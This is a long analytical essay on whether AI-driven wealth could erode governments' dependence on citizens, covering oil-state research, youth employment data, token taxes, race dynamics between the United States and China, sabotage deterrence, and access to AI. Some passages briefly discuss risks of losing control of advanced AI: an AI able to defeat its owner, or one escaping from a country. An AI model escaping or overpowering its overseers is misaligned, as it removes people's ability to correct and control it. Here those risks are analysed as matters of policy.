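Oil states give some evidence of how governments behave when most of their money doesn't come from their people's work. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He thought that low taxes and generous spending made people less inclined to demand a say in government, and that oil paid for larger security forces. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), he reported that much of the developing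 world had become more democratic since 1980 but its oil states had not. They were 50 per cent more likely than other countries to have autocratic rulers.

Comparing oil-rich countries with others can mislead, because a country may have been autocratic before it found oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, was already an absolute monarchy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed each country over time, using records that go back as far as 1800. They found that countries did not generally become more autocratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and if anything became slightly more democratic.

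In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies had kept most of the profits until governments took over their countries' oil industries in the 1970s. When they reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that oil was associated with autocracy from about 1980. On this view, the damage comes from money that goes straight to the government.

That would be a problem for plans to tax AI and share out the proceeds. American AI profits now go to private companies, so the United States resembles an oil country before nationalisation. A government that relied on heavy taxes on those profits would be more like Saudi Arabia, which gets about 75 per cent of its revenue from oil, according to *The Intelligence Curse*. The essay suggests tracking the shares of revenue that governments get from different sources for early signs of the curse. Corporate taxes made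 up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. The United States gets more than four-fifths of its federal revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, although some of that is tax on investment income.

Oil states also differ widely in how well they serve their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had oil and gas income of a little over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and in each country the same autocrat had been in power since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote on these two countries, argue that oil-rich autocrats build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Oman's sultan took power during an armed rebellion that lasted until the mid-1970s. AI that could detect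 and suppress a rebellion early would remove the fear of revolt.

Drago and Laine accept that good institutions can break the curse if they exist before the money arrives. They cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy with honest officials for more than 60 years when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Botswana is a more encouraging example for poor countries. It found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections since. When voters rejected the governing party in 2024, it gave up power peacefully.

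Venezuela shows that democracy isn't always enough to keep a government serving its people. The country had held competitive elections for 18 years when it nationalised its oil industry in 1976, and it was still a democracy when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. He and his successor then used oil money to reward supporters as they took control of the courts and the electoral authorities.

The Gulf states also complicate the argument that governments look after the people whose work they need. About nine in ten people in Qatar are foreigners, who do nearly all of the country's work and have few rights, while citizens receive free services and well-paid government jobs. Work gives people power only if they can withhold it without being deported or replaced, and citizens can receive a large income without producing much. This is somewhat reassuring for Americans, who would still be citizens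 of the leading state, but not for people in other countries.

Existing institutions therefore seem to improve the odds a good deal, but they have been tested under easier conditions than AI might create. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of Norway's state revenue, and most Norwegian adults still work and pay taxes, and could bring the country to a halt by striking. No country has yet stayed democratic after its government stopped needing nearly everyone's work.

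### American workers so far

At the end of 2026, the United States was still far from the point where it no longer needed people's work. PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026) quotes official figures showing that unemployment fell to 4.1 per cent in October and employers added 165,000 jobs. The dispute is about whether AI has begun to hurt people early in their careers.

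*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, revised August 2026) provides the best-known evidence that AI has reduced demand for workers. It uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent after November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed ones. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

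Companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the fall was concentrated in jobs where AI replaces tasks instead of helping with them. In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the relative decline at 16 per cent. The new figure is three points higher, but the two aren't directly comparable because they adjusted only the earlier one for changes within each company. They do say the gap has widened steadily.

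They describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the gap. The pattern weakens when they allow for education, part of it began before generative AI, and it is stronger in their payroll data than in national surveys.

Remote work could be another cause. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Lambert and Schindler examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When analysed separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior. But the same jobs tend to be exposed to both. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

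The timing supports them. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* notes that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out. Joshua Mask's study of pay, hours and employment, described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026), found that new workers earned less in jobs suited to remote work but did not consistently do worse in jobs exposed to AI.

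But Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap they found remains after accounting for remote work, and their data run into 2026, whereas Lambert and Schindler's stop in 2025. AI improved a great deal in between. It seems likely that remote work or something else started the decline and that AI has since added to it, but nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

Unemployment among the newest college graduates has not jumped. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, compared June, July and August 2026, when graduates enter the job market, with the same months of earlier years. The result held even when they counted graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, since a graduate who can't get a programming job may take one in a shop and so not count as unemployed.

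Counts of layoffs are less useful because companies can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026* (2026) reports that American employers cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts between January and October 2026, more than twice as many as in all of 2025. The monthly count fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, even though AI did not get worse over that period. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs attributes 208,000 cuts to AI since May 2023, or about one American job in 760. The same article cites an OECD survey in which employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them.

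For now, the American government depends on its workers for tax revenue. A weaker job market for beginners would matter mainly as an early sign of the intelligence curse, because people who never get a first job can't become the experienced workers companies still want.

### Taxing AI and sharing the proceeds

If wages shrink as a share of income, governments will need to tax something else. Taxing AI companies' profits is difficult because the companies can move their software and patents to subsidiaries in countries with low taxes. Irwin and colleagues instead propose a token tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AI companies already bill customers by the token, and they would owe the government a percentage of what they billed.

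Irwin and colleagues want governments to tax AI use by the number of tokens, and to do so soon, before they lose their reason to care about voters' incomes. The cloud company whose computers ran the model would check the count, first by testing the model from outside and, if necessary, by inspecting the system itself. The country where somebody used the AI would receive the tax, even if the data centre was elsewhere.

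The proposal has large gaps. To avoid discouraging investment, it would tax only final consumers and exempt AI that one business sells to another. A bank that replaced 1,000 clerks with AI might pay nothing on the AI that did their work, while a student using a chatbot would pay. Irwin and colleagues also treat models that people run on their own machines as an unsolved problem, since no cloud company would be measuring their use.

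American income and payroll taxes brought in about $4.4 trillion in 2025. To raise as much, a 10 per cent token tax would need $44 trillion a year of taxable sales, far more than the whole American economy now produces. A token tax could help during a transition, but it would have to be much higher and broader to replace taxes on work.

A public wealth fund would give the government a share of AI companies or compute rather than a claim on their sales. Norway expects its fund to earn 3 per cent a year above inflation. It spends roughly that much, about $9,000 per person at the fund's present size, and leaves the rest invested. Restrepo similarly suggests that a country treat compute as a public resource like land and distribute the returns. A fund would have to buy its shares before AI made them very expensive, and the United States has no general fund of this kind.

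Restrepo also suggests a universal income. Paying every American $12,000 a year would cost about $4.1 trillion, or 13 per cent of today's output. If the economy grew to a hundred times its size, the same payment would cost about 0.13 per cent of output. Drago and Laine worry that competition would prevent such payments, because a state that spent its AI revenue on its people could fall behind one that spent it on more AI. A state with AI dominance would not face that competition and could easily afford to support its people, but it might have fewer reasons to do so.

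### Whether people paid by the state keep any power over it

Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people live comfortably on payments or investments but lose their influence over the economy and the government. They call this relative disempowerment, and consider it a great loss even if nobody becomes poorer. It could also lead to something worse, since people without influence would find it harder to stop a later government from cutting the payments.

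Alaska has tested this on a small scale. It set up an oil fund in 1976 and has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend since 1982, most recently $1,000 in 2025. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor vetoed about half of the dividend. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that residents had no automatic right to the money, because the legislature had to approve it each year. Alaskans could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised much larger dividends, though he didn't deliver most of what he promised. In 2019 he tried to cut $130 million from the state university in a single year, but protests and a campaign to remove him from office made him settle for $70 million over three years.

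Alaska's voters kept some power over their payments and could also defend spending on education. But Alaska is one state in a country that still needs workers, and its people can move to another state. Citizens with weaker rights can lose much more. Kuwait employs most of its working citizens and gives them free health care, and for decades it had the most assertive elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir suspended that parliament for up to four years. His government has since taken citizenship, which entitles Kuwaitis to most benefits, from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had acquired it by marriage.

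Giving people their own shares might protect them better than a yearly payment, because a government would have to take the shares away, whereas it could just stop the payments. But governments do sometimes take people's assets. In 2010 and 2011, Orbán's government in Hungary took over nearly all the savings in compulsory private pension funds, after threatening to deny a state pension to anyone who kept a private account.

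Drago and Laine would prefer people to earn a living with AI of their own rather than depend on payments. Where people do depend on payments, a constitutional right to a share of AI income would help, as would courts and elections that could enforce it. Even so, a government that no longer needed its people's work would lose little money by ignoring them, so they would have to rely mostly on their votes for the influence that their votes and work now give them together.

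## Would several rival AI powers be better than one?

A government that no longer needed its people's work might still treat them well if it feared losing ground to a rival. That is one reason to prefer a balance between several AI powers to dominance by one. No power could dictate terms to the others, since they could refuse and retaliate. Smaller states could get their chips and models from whichever power offered the better deal, which for now would mean the United States or China.

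### What rivalry did for people in the Cold War

The rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union gives some idea of what a balance between AI powers might be like. In 1956 the United States withdrew its offer to help Egypt build a dam at Aswan, and the Soviet Union later helped pay for it. India built a steelworks with Soviet help while importing American wheat. With only one superpower, neither Egypt nor India could have turned to a second one for help.

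Rivalry also helped some people inside the competing states. In *Cold War Civil Rights* (2000), the historian Mary Dudziak describes how American officials worried that racial segregation was costing their country support in Asia and Africa. In 1952 the Justice Department made that argument to the Supreme Court in Brown v. Board of Education, the case that ended legal segregation in state schools. Black Americans had brought the case and done most of the campaigning, but Soviet propaganda gave the government another reason to support them.

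People caught between the two powers often did much worse. Millions died in Korea and Vietnam, where each side armed its allies. The United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, partly because it feared communism. When Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising two years later, the United States stayed out, partly to avoid a nuclear war. The balance stopped the two powers from attacking each other, but it also made each reluctant to help people the other was oppressing.

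Amodei has warned that rival AI blocs could each repress their own people, as in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where three superstates fight a war that none of them can win and their rulers use it to keep people poor and obedient. A rival state protects people from their own government mainly if they can move there, or at least learn how people live there. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. AI that read every message and watched every border would make it harder to leave or to learn about life elsewhere. Rivalry between AI powers would therefore do more for people in countries that were still fairly open.

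### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The economist Kaushik Basu, writing in Mint, stresses that they were used in war only during that period. He argues that nuclear restraint took hold only after the Soviet Union and others had the bomb too, and that the same may be true of AI. He concludes that the United States has no reason to develop AI at full speed, even if China refuses to sign an agreement.

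The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of 1945. But both attacks came within a month of the first test, at the end of a world war. The United States kept its monopoly for another four years without using the bomb again. It also held back in the Korean War, when it had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. Fear of retaliation can't fully explain this restraint, so it must have had other causes, such as public horror at what the bomb had done.

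The atomic monopoly also gave the United States less control than one might expect. Soviet-backed communists took power across eastern Europe, including Czechoslovakia in February 1948. That June, Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Washington sent bombers to Britain as a warning, but none could carry atomic bombs. An airlift of food and coal saved the city. The United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and 50 in 1948, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. The bomb may have discouraged Stalin from going further, but nobody knows what he would have done without it.

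In 1946 the United States offered to give up its bombs to an international authority under the Baruch Plan, but only after inspections and controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and the talks failed. Some people wanted the United States to use its nuclear monopoly before it ended. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) recalls that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. Scholars still argue over whether he meant more than a threat. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, with help from spies, about four years before the date the CIA had thought most likely.

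America's years as the only nuclear power show that a monopoly on a terrible weapon can be brief, and that its holder may not be able or willing to use it to control everyone else. They are much weaker evidence about AI dominance. Stalin could still refuse American terms in 1948, so the United States was not dominant. A state might also use superintelligence to design better weapons, find spies and run an occupied country, none of which atomic bombs could do. And it could use its AI every day without any single act as shocking as Hiroshima.

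### The case for a single leader

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most general argument for having one power in charge. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), he argues that a world with a single highest decision-maker could avoid arms races because it would have no rival powers. It could also solve global coordination problems, in which each country does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. For example, every country might want slower AI development but refuse to slow down alone.

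Bostrom's singleton could be a democratic world government or a set of rules that everyone had to obey, as well as a dictatorship or a single dominant state. He warns that if a singleton goes bad, so does the whole of civilisation. He shows what a well-behaved singleton could do, but gives no reason to expect a state that won an AI race to become one.

There is a theory from economics for why a dominant state might serve others. In *The World in Depression* (1973), Charles Kindleberger argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilised the world economy. In his view, one country had to keep its markets open to other countries' goods, keep lending abroad and rescue banks in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing. Political scientists developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that open trade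 and other international public goods depend on a dominant state.

The reasoning is simple. If a public good costs C, is worth B to the whole world, and a state receives a share s of that benefit, it gains from paying the entire bill itself when

sB > C

Suppose worldwide monitoring for new diseases costs 10 and is worth 40. A state that receives half of the benefit gains 20, so it will pay even if nobody else contributes. Two rivals that each receive a fifth gain only 8, so neither will pay alone, but they could split the cost because together they gain 16. Duncan Snidal argued in *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) that a small group of states can therefore supply public goods too. They have to reach an agreement and keep it, but can do so without submitting to a dominant state.

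Under that condition, a dominant state has no reason to pay for goods that help only outsiders. A state strong enough to keep trade open can also close it. In 2025 the United States, still the world's largest economy, raised its tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s.

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a more political version of the theory. It argues that the United States made its power acceptable after 1945 by joining institutions, such as NATO, that limited how it could use that power. Its allies gained a voice and some protection, and followed it without being coerced. But the United States wanted willing followers partly because it faced the Soviet Union and expected its relative power to decline. A state with AI dominance might have neither reason to accept such limits.

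### How a race could trap its winner

Even for people who would prefer a single dominant AI power, it matters how a country would become one. A balance between rivals may also be hard to reach. If small leads in AI widen by themselves, rivals can stay level only by racing each other or by agreeing to stop.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the usual case for an American race to superintelligence and examine what else it implies. The case assumes that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage to the first state that builds it, and that states are rational, well-informed and intent on survival. Without these assumptions, there would be no need to build it first.

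If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence, because it could make their nuclear weapons useless. They might then attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. They could start with hacking or conventional missiles, and hope the United States would not risk its cities by responding with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this danger: rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, the project might stay secret, or rivals might believe they could still win. The last seems closest to the situation in 2026, with China about half a year behind. But if a rival thinks it can win, the race stays close and the leader has no time for safety work.

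The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in ability, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap also gives developers the least time to find out whether their AI obeys them, and an AI able to defeat a superpower's army could defeat its owner's too. The third danger is that whoever controlled such an AI would have enormous power at home. If the project were fast and secret, voters would have no say in what happened next, and a democracy that won the race might not remain democratic.

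Basu compares the competition between AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whether or not the other does. Katzke and Futerman call the contest between states a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back but will race if it expects the other to race. The invented numbers below illustrate the difference.

| What a country does | Its result if the rival holds back | Its result if the rival races |
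|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Races, and winning is safe | 5 | 1 |
| Races, with an 80 per cent chance of escaping each of the three dangers | 2.6 | 1 |

When winning is safe, racing is better in both columns. In the last row, the winner has to escape war, loss of control and dictatorship in turn. Its chance of escaping all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent, which reduces the prize from 5 to about 2.6. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, the country should hold back too when

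4p > 2.6p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 0.41. Inspections that made each side more confident about the other could therefore stop the race.

The result depends on how large the dangers are. Someone who thought the chance of escaping each one was 95 per cent would value winning at about 4.3 and face the prisoner's dilemma again. It also depends on who is choosing. Concentrated power is a disaster for voters, but a president or a party leader might welcome it. Such a leader would count only the first two dangers, value winning at 3.2, and hold back only if the rival seemed at least 56 per cent likely to do the same. Ordinary people in both countries therefore have more reason to want restraint than the leaders who would negotiate it.

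Verification may also be harder than Katzke and Futerman suggest. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to distinguish from civilian AI. But in 2026, the companies closest to superintelligence sell their models to millions of customers and train new ones on the same kinds of chips they use to serve those customers.

The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the entente strategy because nobody yet knows how to control AGI, so he thinks it hardly matters whether America or China builds it first. He proposes that each country, out of self-interest, ban its companies from building AI they can't control, while still competing over AI tools that stay under human direction. Those tools could still provide many of the medical and economic benefits that Amodei hopes for.

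This objection is decisive if the problem of controlling AI is unlikely to be solved in time. If it is solved, Tegmark's argument is much weaker, but the other two dangers described in *The Manhattan Trap* remain. A long lead would help democracies solve the problem only if their rivals allowed them to have one and they used it to work on safety.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks (who runs an AI safety organisation), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (who then led the data company Scale AI) expect rivals to interfere with each other's AI projects and want to use that as a deterrent. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance because it would expect others to sabotage its project. Sabotage could escalate from covert attacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on a data centre. They think the AI superpowers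 are already in this position, because such projects are fairly easy to damage.

"Superintelligence Strategy" recommends several measures to keep the threat of sabotage from causing a war. States should tell one another in advance which steps would lead to which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. If this worked, no state could gain enough of a lead to dominate, and the rivals would not have to trust each other.

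Critics doubt that threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project would work like nuclear deterrence. A country knows when a nuclear bomb has hit it and can retaliate afterwards, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, when nobody is sure how close it is. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence needs clear red lines that both sides can observe, and that the proposal does not yet provide them. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American policy institute, also questioned the comparison with nuclear weapons in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025).

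Even if spies are usually right, most of the projects that states sabotage could be harmless. Suppose 5 of 100 large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and spies recognise 90 per cent of those but wrongly suspect 10 per cent of the rest. On average, they would flag 4.5 real bids and 9.5 harmless projects. If states sabotaged every flagged project, about two in three attacks would hit a project that threatened nobody, and each attack could start a war. More thorough inspections would reduce these mistakes, but a state willing to accept them could probably sign a treaty instead.

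Sabotage may not work for long. A developer can store copies of a model in several places and resume training elsewhere, and the state with the best AI may also be the best at defending its computers. Sabotage would also harm people in countries outside the conflict. If hospitals in Kenya relied on an American data centre, a Chinese attack on it would harm Kenyans.

### Talks between the United States and China

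By the end of 2026 the American and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI, but had agreed on little that either could check. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported their "first AI dialogue" in September, although officials had already met about AI in Geneva in 2024. Trump and Xi also agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

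On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own.

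The Chinese account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua said Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the American version would extend that promise to other weapons. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human has to do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

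The two countries also kept competing. In the week of the summit, the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in Shenzhen.

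An incident channel could still prevent a war if an AI escaped from one country and the other mistook its actions for an attack. It would do much less to stop a race, because neither side could use it to check whether the other was holding back. In the trust dilemma, the talks may have raised p slightly, but China could infer from the chip restrictions that the United States still meant to win.

### Proposals to slow down

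Companies have gone further than governments. When Amodei called for slower development in September, he also asked Washington to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, describes the hostile Chinese reaction. China has little reason to join a plan under which America slows down and China falls further behind. Such a plan is closer to a slower version of the entente strategy than to an agreement between equals.

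Cooperation between American companies also ran into legal trouble within days. A lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow down, which it said could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Competition law normally protects customers from collusion, but here it could prevent the one kind of agreement that would let each company slow down without losing to the others.

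On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei set out what Anthropic would do alone and what the law should require. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that for 14 days after training a new frontier model, Anthropic will not use it to help develop later ones. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

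Amodei proposed a federal law that would require companies to assess risks before each new training run and give access to outside evaluators, and would let a regulator block dangerous models. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, but there is no agreed way to measure that.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence by racing itself, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this even if competitors copy them.

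If every American company waited six weeks and China did not, the American lead, estimated at six and a half months, might shrink by about a fifth. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models that an American delay would slow them down too. A delay by only one company would reduce the lead even less, and would do correspondingly little to slow the race.

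The US government has so far preferred voluntary promises. On 3 December, its officials met the six companies that had signed the White House accord. The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes the White House. These standards might make American AI safer, but China can't inspect them and has promised nothing in return.

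Other countries have little part in this, although their people would suffer from a war or an escaped AI as much as Americans or Chinese would. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes to change that. enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek account of reporting by Politico, describes his plan to use Britain's year in charge of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a safety "pact" by a summit in Manchester in November 2027. One person familiar with the plan called it a potential victory for middle powers. Middle powers can bring two rivals into negotiations more easily than they could overrule a single dominant state, but the pact would need both Washington and Beijing to agree.

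## Would ordinary people gain more from AI that everyone can use?

Whether one state dominates AI or several compete, most people would depend on decisions made in Washington or Beijing. Broad access to AI close to the frontier might reduce that dependence. AI companies, governments and campaigners nearly all say they want AI to be accessible, but they often mean different things by "accessible".

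### Four kinds of access

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four aims that people often treat as one. Sharing the use of AI means a nurse or a farmer can afford it and has the internet connection to use it. Sharing its development means people outside the big companies can build or adapt models, as more than 1,000 volunteers did with BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Sharing profits means people receive some of the money AI earns, whether or not they use it. Sharing governance means the people AI affects have some influence over how companies and governments build, release and restrict it.

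People can use AI, share in its profits or have a say in its rules without having all three. A Kenyan student with a free chatbot can use AI but gets no share of the profits and has no say in the rules. A Norwegian pensioner gets some of the profits through her country's oil fund, which owns shares in AI companies, even if she never uses AI herself.

The aims can also conflict. AI that discovers drugs is useful to fairly few researchers, but other people could use it to find new poisons. If the public had a say, it might restrict the tool and share the medicines instead. Seger and colleagues therefore put governance first, and would rather call wide use "broad accessibility" than democratisation. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that AI is democratic only if the public helps to govern it, and proposes levels for judging a company's progress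 towards that.

### The argument for spreading AI widely

AI companies have argued for wide access for years. Seger and colleagues quote Microsoft's promise to take AI "from the ivory towers and make it accessible to all". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value went to a handful of companies on the American West Coast. Emad Mostaque, who ran the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, argued that people in Vietnam should build AI for themselves because they know best what they need. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he wanted the benefits, access and governance of AGI to be "widely and fairly shared".

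These statements are easy to make, and companies profit when more people use their products. Such commitments can also weaken quickly, as Meta's did. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg argued that publishing models would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. A year later, in *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

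The argument doesn't depend on the companies' motives. Someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor or lawyer could get advice on a phone, and someone with little schooling could use AI to write a formal complaint. People who had downloaded an open-weight model would also keep it through a shutdown like Fable's in June 2026. Microsoft thinks open-weight models are also lowering costs and making AI easier to adapt to local needs, according to Blu Radio's *Colombia se consolida como el país líder de Sudamérica*.

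Drago and Laine, who named the intelligence curse, go further and propose spreading AI in ways that give people something of their own and keep them useful to the powerful. In the short term, they would delay AI that replaces workers and build tools that make workers more productive. Small firms would adapt models to their own trade and keep control of their data. The longer this period lasted, the more time people would have to acquire skills, savings and businesses before human work lost its value.

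After that, each person would have AI that followed their own wishes and judgement and earned an income for them. The state would tax people, as it does now, so it would still have a reason to want them to prosper. The law would forbid AI systems to own assets or sit on company boards, so that a human always owned what the systems produced. Drago and Laine call this owned power, as opposed to power that somebody else lends and can take back. They also want strong defences against misuse, because a disaster would give governments a reason to lock AI down.

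The Intelligence Curse supports the idea with an example from the history of weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could afford bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. AI resembles iron in that anyone can copy a published model for almost nothing, but running one takes chips, which are still relatively scarce.

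### Who uses AI so far

AI of a given quality gets cheaper very fast. Stanford HAI's 2025 survey found that the price of a model about as good as the original ChatGPT fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024. But the best AI may not get cheaper. Drago and Laine cite a report that OpenAI planned to charge up to $20,000 a month for its most advanced systems. They worry about a period in which AI that can do a skilled job costs about $20,000 a year. At that price, a company could cheaply replace an employee with AI that the employee couldn't afford to use.

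For simple questions, AI can already be cheaper than the web. *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, Jun Ho Choi and colleagues, studied 469 teachers in Sierra Leone who sent a chatbot about 40,000 questions over 17 months. Loading a thousand web search results cost $2.41 in mobile data alone, while a thousand AI answers cost $0.30 in total, because a text answer uses far less data than a web page. Other teachers, who did not know which answers came from the AI, rated its answers more helpful and more often correct than the search results.

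The number of users has grown accordingly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026) reports Microsoft's estimate that 18.8 per cent of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73.3 per cent in the United Arab Emirates.

| Period | North | South | Gap in percentage points | North's share divided by South's |
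|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January to March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April to June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) calls this a widening gap, and it is widening in percentage points, but use has grown at almost the same rate in both groups, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. At the latest quarter's pace, the South would reach the North's present level in about four years. That is slow for a technology that changes every few months, though much faster than electricity spread.

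The estimates are rough. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, start from anonymous records of activity on Microsoft's products and adjust for people who use other devices. Our World in Data warns in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that the figures for Russia, Iran and parts of China are less certain. ETN reports in *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille* that Microsoft does not yet count some newer services and expects China's figure to rise once it does. The measure also counts someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day.

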